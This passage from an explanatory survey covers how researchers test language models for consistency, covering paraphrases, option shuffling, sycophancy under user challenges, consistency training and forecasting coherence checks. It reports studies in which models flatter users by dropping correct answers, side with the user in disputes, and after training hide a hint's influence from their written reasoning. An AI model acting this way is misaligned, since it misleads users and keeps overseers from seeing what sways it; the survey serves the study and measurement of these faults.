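The last two rows are a better guide because they use answers that GPT-3.5 wrote and people labelled. In those rows, rewording added about 7 points. The gains were similar for GPT-4, from 0.80 to 0.87 and from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

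### Prompt multiplicity

Ganesh and colleagues use the term prompt multiplicity for a model that gives different answers to individual questions under equivalent prompts, even though its overall accuracy hardly changes. They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. Self-consistency, which applies to a single question, is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. If a share sₐ of the prompts leads to option a, and the two prompts are independent draws, then

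self-consistency = Σₐ sₐ²

Suppose a tester puts four questions to a model under four equivalent prompts:

| Question | Right answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | C | C | C | C | 1 |
| 3 | D | D | D | D | A | 0.625 |
| 4 | A | B | C | B | A | 0.375 |

Self-consistency for question 3 is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The model gets two of the four questions right under each prompt, so its accuracy is always 50%. But its answers to questions 3 and 4 change between prompts, so the ambiguity is also 50%. The model gives the same wrong answer to question 2 every time, so self-consistency for that question is perfect.

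Ganesh and colleagues count a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 prompts, a question that gets one answer 18 times and another twice scores 0.82, so it counts as stable, although it still adds to the ambiguity.

The tests covered 16 open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The next table shows results for two of the models on three of the benchmarks. In Wiki-FACTOR, a model must pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and Med-HALT contains medical exam questions.

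| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Llama 2 13B Chat: accuracy, ambiguity | Llama 3 8B Instruct: accuracy, ambiguity | Ambiguity, all 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six worked examples (50 versions) | 33%, 22% | 39%, 17% | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording (10 versions) | 50%, 47% | 48%, 42% | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the options (20 versions) | 35%, 61% | 35%, 31% | 31–70% |

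Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on Med-HALT varied little between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.4 points), but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed. Llama 3 8B Instruct was just as accurate, but its answers changed half as often. It made more of its mistakes consistently, so a consistency test would catch fewer of them.

Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept answering that the mouse would ask for a glass of milk, which is the plot of a children's book. On Med-HALT, the model often gave different numbers in answer to the same question. For example, it gave the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth variously as one, two, three and four.

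Ganesh and colleagues attribute this contrast to the questions, since TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also changed the prompts differently for the two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA they only shuffled the examples before the question, without rewording it. Some errors that persisted through 50 shuffles might disappear if the question were reworded. On Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options, which also reveals any preference for a position.

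### Whether detectors respond only to consistency

The results for individual scores further weaken Ganesh and colleagues' claim that detectors detect consistency and not correctness. One of their four detection scores, which they call SelfCheck, separated right from wrong answers significantly on Wiki-FACTOR (p = 0.001) and Med-HALT (p = 0.003), and narrowly missed significance on TruthfulQA (p = 0.065). It also separated stable from unstable answers significantly on every dataset except Wiki-FACTOR (p = 0.058).

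This score is a form of self-evaluation, the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether its chosen answer is correct. Despite its name, it doesn't use resampling. The other three scores don't either, so the study doesn't directly test SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy.

The p-values also don't measure how well a detector works. For each model, Ganesh and colleagues averaged the score over all right and all wrong answers, then tested whether the difference tended to have the same sign across the 16 models. If right answers scored better by only 0.01 in every model, the p-value would be 0.00003, yet the score would be almost useless for judging a single answer. A detector that worked very well on nine models but scored wrong answers better on the other seven could easily fail the test.

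The results for correctness are also somewhat fragile. When Ganesh and colleagues lowered the stability threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the number of significant results for right versus wrong answers fell from six to four out of twelve. This is odd, because the threshold should not affect whether an answer is right. A safer reading is that these detectors respond mainly to consistency, and to correctness to the extent that the two are correlated. Tan and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this by computing separate AUROCs for consistent and inconsistent errors.

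### Free-text answers

Multiple-choice questions restrict what a model can say. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested free-text answers from 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The study used checked paraphrases, turned off random sampling, and graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

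GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. Taking the most common grade across the wordings of each question gave 75.1%. Grades varied across wordings for 21.0% of questions, and the most common grade differed from the original one for 9.1%, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For Qwen3 1.7B they cancelled out exactly, although 23.1% of the grades changed.

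GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 29.7% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and to 7.7% of problems in MATH-500. These figures don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so its answers probably changed on more than 29.7% of the SimpleQA questions.

Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer under at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it reliably. This overestimates what the model knows when guesses are likely to be right. A model that guesses at random on each of six wordings of a yes-or-no question will get at least one right 98% of the time.

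### Retrieval adds its own instability

Many systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Rewording the question can then change which documents the system finds as well as how the model responds to them. Ganesh and colleagues tested this using keyword search on a Wikipedia collection, with ten paraphrases of each question.

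Retrieval increased the number of consistently right answers, but it also turned some consistent errors into unstable ones. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, different paraphrases retrieved different documents for 27% of the questions the model consistently got right, 45% of those it consistently got wrong and 73% of those with unstable answers. Results were similar for the other models. The pattern was much weaker on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, where the documents changed for at least 80% of questions in every category.

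One Wiki-FACTOR item concerns Tony Tarracino, a bar owner who retired in 1989. Without retrieval, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually picked a continuation saying that he retired in 1992. With retrieval, it picked the right year only when the paraphrase retrieved a document containing that year, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. The drop was an improvement because it exposed an error that had been stable. In another example, the model's answer was right until some paraphrases retrieved unrelated documents, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49.

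A tester can rerun the paraphrases with the documents held fixed to find out whether the search or the model caused a disagreement. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) takes this approach. With Qwen2.5 3B, average accuracy was similar for the original questions, the paraphrases, and the paraphrases with fixed documents. Individual answers can change even when average accuracy doesn't, so the tester has to compare the answers themselves.

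### Shuffling the options

A tester can reorder the options in a multiple-choice question without changing any of the words. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models this way on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in each position. If a question about Australia's capital has four options, a model that always picks "Canberra" chooses each letter once across the rotations, while a model that always picks letter A chooses four different cities.

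A question whose answer never changes therefore adds equally to the count for every letter. Any unevenness in the overall counts must come from questions whose answers change with the order. Ok and colleagues call the share of such questions the flip rate, which is the same as ambiguity measured over the rotations. They show that

σ = F × s

where F is the flip rate, σ is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and s is the same standard deviation for the flipping questions alone.

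A model that flips often and mildly favors A can have the same σ as one that flips rarely but strongly favors A when it does. Suppose the first model flips on 30% of four-option questions and chooses A in 40% of its answers to those questions, with the rest split evenly among the other options. Then s is 0.087 and σ is 0.026. If the second model flips on only 10% of questions but chooses A in 70% of its answers to those, again with the rest split evenly, s is 0.26 and σ is still 0.026.

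Accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is partly arithmetic, because a question on which the model flips produces at least one wrong answer. A model with 99% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 4% of them, which makes position bias hard to see in strong models on easy tests. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four hosted models by Tamba, in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the options of law school admission questions had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of eight reasoning models. One of them, GPT-5, answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly in their original order.

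Ok and colleagues also tested three recent OpenAI models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and repeated one ordering as a control. The table shows how often two answers to the same question differed.

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering made a statistically clear difference only for GPT-6 Luna, and none of the three models showed a significant preference for a position. Without the control, a tester might have blamed the order for changes that would have happened anyway. Rewording tests need the same control. Faghih and colleagues switched off sampling, but a hosted model's output can still vary, so some of the changes in GPT-4.1's grades may not be due to wording.

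A large test can also make a tiny preference look important. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model chose the first of five options in 22.1% of 29,580 runs on escalation scenarios. That is only about two percentage points above the 20% expected from an even split, but the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁷.

Removing the effect of order doesn't necessarily remove errors. One common fix is to ask each question with its options in a given order and then in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities, and pick the option with the highest product. On the open models, this raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 points. Among the questions whose answers stopped changing with the order, about 39% ended up with a wrong answer. A consistency test would flag those questions before the fix but pass them afterwards.

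### Paraphrases that change the question

Rewording tests raise false alarms mainly when the paraphrase changes the question's meaning. If a tester rewords "What is the capital of Australia?" as "What is Australia's leading city?", a model can reasonably answer "Canberra" to the first and "Sydney" to the second. Shuffling options mostly avoids this problem, although an option such as "both A and B" changes meaning when different options take those labels.

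Automatic paraphrases are often faulty. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human reviewers accepted only about 33% of ChatGPT's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's at switching sentences between the active and passive voice. Many of the rejected attempts failed to make the requested change, which is a different fault from changing the meaning. Ganesh and colleagues did not check the paraphrases they used for Wiki-FACTOR or the retrieval experiments, so some of the instability in those results may come from questions whose meaning changed.

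Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases in several stages. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and software dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since near-copies would hardly test the model. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate entailment model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Finally, people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set, asked the same thing.

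Even that error rate matters, because one bad paraphrase can make a whole set look inconsistent. If 5% of paraphrases change the question's meaning and each question has five paraphrases, about 23% of questions will have at least one faulty version, close to the 21.0% of TruthfulQA questions on which GPT-4.1 got mixed grades. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since a faulty paraphrase often won't change the grade, and Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. Before acting on a single flagged answer, a tester should still read the paraphrases that caused the flag.

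The instructions given to a model that writes or judges paraphrases also matter. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tells the model writing the paraphrases to avoid negations, which can easily reverse a question's meaning. *SPARTA* (2025) warns that a definition such as "alternative expressions of the same meaning" is too broad for a model to apply reliably, and accepts only paraphrases that the judge scores 5.

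*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supplements similarity scores with ratings from three people, who judge whether two prompts require the same task. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues also included sentence pairs that were not paraphrases. Their annotators agreed with the intended label on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs, so they were not simply approving everything. Paraphrases that pass such checks can also provide a noise baseline for tests of social bias.

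## Adding context that should not change the answer

A tester can also leave the question unchanged and add context that is irrelevant to the true answer. If a model names Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but names Melbourne when the user adds "I think it's Melbourne", the user's opinion changed the answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

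In a suggested-answer test, the tester asks the question alone, then asks it again in a new conversation with an opinion or a hint added. In a challenge test, the tester objects to the model's answer in the same conversation, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Some tests also add a persona, such as an agreeable assistant or a user who claims to be an expert.

### The first large tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 70B Chat. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. An apology doesn't always lead to a new answer, so the researchers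 also asked each assistant for a final answer and separately counted how often it changed from right to wrong.

Even when the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on human ratings. In the ratings they studied, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

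Changing an answer after a challenge is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Only 37% of the answers that draw an objection are right, so the model should doubt an answer when a user objects to it. In a benchmark, the tester objects to every answer, so an objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong, but nothing in the prompt reveals this.

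### Twenty changed answers

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. After a challenge, each changes 20 answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong to right | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 2 | 2 |
| Right answers after the challenge | 56 | 84 |
| Share of right answers lost | 16/70 = 23% | 2/70 = 3% |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 2/30 = 7% | 16/30 = 53% |

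Both models have a raw change rate of 20%, but the challenge made model A much worse and model B much better. The last two rows show the difference because they divide each kind of change by the number of answers that could have changed that way.

Published figures have the same problem. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. It reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but that total combines changes from wrong to right (43.52% of all cases) with changes from right to wrong (14.66%). Gemini had the highest total rate but the lowest rate of changes from right to wrong, so the total alone would make the least harmful of the three models look the worst. *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval gives the same label to yielding without new evidence and to correcting a mistake after a valid challenge.

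A change from wrong to right doesn't prove that the model reconsidered the question. On yes-or-no questions, a model that reverses every answer when challenged will correct all its mistakes and lose all its right answers. Testers therefore need to measure how often answers change in each direction, from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Changes toward the suggestion

When the tester suggests a particular wrong option, another useful measure is how often the model switches to that option. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, define two rates. For each of n questions, let u be 1 if the model picks the suggested option without the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. Let b be the same for the prompt with the suggestion. Then

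toward = (1/n) Σ max(0, b − u)

away = (1/n) Σ max(0, u − b)

The toward rate includes switches from one wrong answer to another, so it isn't the same as the rate of changes from right to wrong.

Imran and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling noise inflates these rates. Suppose a model picks the suggested option 20% of the time whether or not anyone suggests it. With one sample per prompt, the toward rate will be 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, even though the suggestion has no effect. The away rate will also be 16%, so subtracting one from the other correctly gives zero. But subtraction can also hide real effects. If a suggestion makes the model more likely to pick the suggested option on half the questions and equally less likely on the other half, the difference is again zero. Taking several samples per prompt and comparing the rates question by question avoids both problems.

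Testing at temperature zero removes most of the noise but can hide the effect of the added context. If a model changes its answer in 20% of sampled replies to a challenge, it keeps the answer in the other 80%, so a test at temperature zero may record no change.

Comparing models on questions with added context also requires their scores on the questions without it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models when users stated false beliefs. Their error rates were already 6.8 points higher on the questions without added context, so only about 4 points of the gap relate to the false beliefs.

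### How the wording of a challenge affects the score

In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues used objections of four strengths, from a bare objection to one with a fabricated citation, and presented them either before or after the model's answer. They found more sycophancy when the objection came first. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two weakest strengths, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also names one and tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

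The table shows results for two of the models, each tested on 42 questions it first got right and 40 it first got wrong, with 20 samples per question. The user pushed toward a wrong answer when the model had first been right, and toward the right answer when it had first been wrong.

| Objection | Qwen2.5 3B: right answers lost | Qwen2.5 3B: wrong answers corrected | Qwen3 4B: right answers lost | Qwen3 4B: wrong answers corrected |
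|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer, no alternative named | 18.5% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| After the answer, alternative named | 43.5% | 77.8% | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| Before the answer, alternative named | 24.6% | 83.1% | 6.9% | 79.9% |

Across all their comparisons, naming an alternative answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points. Some of this increase is expected, because an objection that names the right answer gives the model that answer. When both the early and late objections named an alternative, the early one had less influence in three of five comparisons, the opposite of SycEval's result.

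When given an alternative after it had answered, Qwen2.5 3B switched to correct suggestions more often than to wrong ones (77.8% against 43.5%). The correctness of the suggestion may have mattered, or the model's wrong answers may already have been less stable than its right ones.

Even the position of a formatting instruction can affect whether a model keeps a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues took an instruction to reply with a single letter out of the objection and put it in the original question. On 36 multiple-choice questions that both models first got right, this raised the share of correct answers lost by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5 3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3 4B. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, but the opposite effects suggest that benchmarks with different fixed templates could rank models differently.

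The assistant's persona also affects the results. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared personas ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Across this range, the rate of incorrect changes rose from 3.0% to 9.7% after a suggested answer and from 4.2% to 15.4% after "Are you sure?" Sycophancy scores therefore depend on the model's instructions and the tester's template as well as on the model itself.

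### Disputes with no agreed answer

A tester can look for sycophancy even when nobody knows the right answer. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about cleaning. Each prompt gave both people's accounts in full and asked which side was right. Only the labels "my side" and "their side" and the order of the accounts changed between versions of a prompt. A model that judges the dispute on its content should favour the same person whichever one is the user.

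GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B tended to favour the user. Making a person the user multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of siding with that person by about 11,000 on average (9.34 on a logarithmic scale). This number makes the effect sound larger than it is, because models often put nearly all their probability on one word. Moving from 99% to 99.9999% multiplies the odds by about 10,000 without changing the verdict in practice.

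The average also hid a minority of disputes in which GPT-4.1 leaned against the user. With an instruction not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and leaned against the user on average, while Qwen2.5 7B still strongly favoured the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) similarly found that such an instruction protected correct answers better in some models than in others.

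Christian and Mazor had more success with a blind comparison. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, asked the model for a verdict, and then showed it that verdict alongside the original dispute. GPT-4.1 adopted the blind verdict in 79% of cases, which reduced its bias toward the user. However, it still adopted the verdict more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%).

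### Errors that pass

A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital passes these tests, as it passes resampling. If the user suggests Melbourne, a test that counts how often the model picks the suggested wrong answer will score "Sydney" as successful resistance.

A model that resists changing its answers can score well on a benchmark that reports only how many right answers it gives up. When the user objected after Qwen3 4B had answered, the model gave up only 1% to 2% of its right answers, which is close to a perfect score. But it also left 58% of its wrong answers uncorrected when the user named the right answer, and 86% when the user named no answer.

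Some tests exclude questions that the model initially gets wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 exam questions that all the tested models first answer correctly, and counts only changes from right to wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to stay correct when the options swap places. These filters make it clearer that a change is a mistake, since the model could answer the question before the user intervened. But these tests can't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

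A sycophantic model may also keep its correct answer while praising a bad argument, which SycEval misses because it grades answers as right or wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested for this separately by comparing feedback on the same poem or argument when the user claimed to like or dislike it. Different tests may not measure the same trait. *PARROT* (2025) describes a benchmark called Syco-bench, whose tests, such as those for siding with the user and accepting delusions, correlate only weakly (r below 0.3), so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another.

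### Training a model to ignore the addition

Developers can use the same pairs of prompts to train a model. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no hint and store its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a hint toward a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to produce the stored response when it gets the prompt with the hint.

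Nobody has to check whether the stored answer is right.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on suggested answers and tested it on new sets of questions with nine kinds of hint. For most hints, they measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. For challenges and answer order, they measured how often the answer changed. The control model received extra training on its own responses to plain prompts.

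| Hint | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight hints not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

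The training carried over to most of the other hints, but it hardly affected position bias. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because reordering adds no text for the model to learn to ignore. The control also improved on most hints, so extra training alone accounts for some of the gain.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried the method on newer models. They compared it with activation consistency training, which trains the model to have similar internal activations on the two prompts rather than similar responses. The next table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and its accuracy on the same exam questions without suggestions.

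| Model | Avoided the suggestion: before, response training, activation training | Accuracy: before, response training, activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0%, 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

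The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points, while Gemini, which started higher and ran with its reasoning mode off, gained at most 3.2 points. When the prompts contained no suggestions, accuracy rose or fell by less than 3 points. Both methods therefore made the models less susceptible to suggestions without teaching them many new correct answers.

### Why a trained model's pass means less

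Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with a hint as it gives without one, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. Before training, a hint changes 14 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones. Of the 74 answers that don't change, 18 (about 24%) are wrong. This is lower than the overall error rate of 30%, so stability is weak evidence that an answer is right.

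Now suppose training works perfectly and the model always gives the same answer with or without the hint. All 100 answers pass the test, including the 30 wrong ones, 12 of which the hint used to expose. The model is more useful to someone who asks leading questions, but passing the test no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Passing a test with the kind of hint used in training is also weaker evidence of how a model handles other hints. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, OpenAI's small open model, to ignore arguments for wrong answers. Both followed such arguments less often afterwards. But GPT OSS 20B did not improve on average across five other kinds of hint, mainly because it became more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its previous turn.

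Training can also make models less likely to mention a hint in their written reasoning when it sways them, which gives readers less warning of its influence. Imran and colleagues attribute this to training the models to copy whole responses to plain prompts, since those responses never mention a hint. They propose rewarding the model only for choosing the hinted option equally often with and without the hint. This largely preserved mentions of the hint, although GPT OSS 20B mentioned the hint used in training less often.

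Another danger is that the plain answer may already be sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, then applied consistency training. Activation training raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 18.8 points on average. Response training raised it by 10.0 points, but results varied so much between runs that this increase may be due to chance. Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their models had already learned to flatter, whereas ordinary models usually give acceptable answers to plain prompts. Across the consistency methods they compared on Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base models but hardly changed in the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

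## Checking whether answers contradict one another

A tester can also ask a different question and check whether the answer is consistent with the first answer. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital passes any test that only repeats that question. But if it also says that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra and that the parliament meets in the capital, its three answers can't all be true.

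The table lists the main checks of this kind.

| Check | Example questions | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the bill pass? Will it fail to pass? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Reverse question | Is 61 smaller than 72? Is 61 larger than 72? | Exactly one "yes" |
| Partition | Will party A win? Party B? Anyone else? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Consequence | Will she win by at least 5 points? By at least 1 point? | The first probability is no higher than the second |
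| Conditional probability | How likely is A? How likely is B if A happens? How likely are both? | The first two probabilities multiply to give the third |
| Transitivity | Is X better than Y? Y than Z? X than Z? | The answers don't form a cycle |
| Generating and judging | Write a haiku. Is this a haiku? | "Yes" to the second question |

### Probabilities that add up to 1.2

Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.7 chance of passing and, in a separate conversation, a 0.5 chance of not passing. Exactly one of these will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 1. The model's probabilities add up to 1.2, so at least one is too high. The second is wrong if the true chance of passing is 0.7, the first is wrong if it is 0.5, and both are wrong if it is 0.6. The sum is 1.2 in all three cases, so this test can't show which number to correct.

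One way to measure the contradiction is to treat the probabilities as prices. Suppose the model pays 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Whoever sells it both tickets collects £1.20, pays out £1 whatever happens, and keeps 20p. A set of bets that guarantees the model a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

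### Answers that people cannot grade

Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for models whose answers people can't grade, either because the model is better than they are or because nobody knows the outcome yet. One test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Even a beginner can see that rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random testing did, so random testing can make a strong model look more reliable than it is.

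They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model denied bail to a defendant but granted bail to the same defendant with a worse criminal record.

Consistency violations on questions about future events were scored from 0 to 1, and those above 0.2 counted as strong. The table shows the share of strong violations for two models in 2023.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
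|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as a sprint record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For negation, the score is the distance of the sum from 1, so the bill example scores 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between two products, so a gap of only 0.04 also scores 0.2.

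Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten checks on a common scale based on betting profits. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the score is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The bill example scores 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, score about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so they are also off by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the formula gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1.

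### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy for 2024 versions of eight models. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. The first figure in each pair is for prediction-market questions and the second for questions based on news articles.

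| Check | Violations by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| All ten checks | – | 0.62, 0.49 |

By the study's formulas, a forecaster that knows nothing and answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and consequence. The three it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a check is more informative if an ignorant forecaster can't pass it.

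Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link in newer models. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a stock's recent returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. They measured inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which would be 0.1 in the bill example. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rank correlation between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score was 0.91.

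Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that removing contradictions makes a forecaster more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. The next table shows how three corrections changed the Brier score and the violations of the consequence check.

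| Correction | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model revise them without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Have a specially trained model revise them, using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −82.5% |

The first two corrections removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. In the bill example, the nearest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. If the true chance of passing is 0.7, this correction changes a correct forecast of 0.7 to 0.6. The third method did better partly because it could weigh the evidence for each forecast. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%.

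Improving one kind of consistency can worsen another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions reduced its average violation score by 15% but raised its score for negation by 46%.

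### Why testers should ask the questions separately

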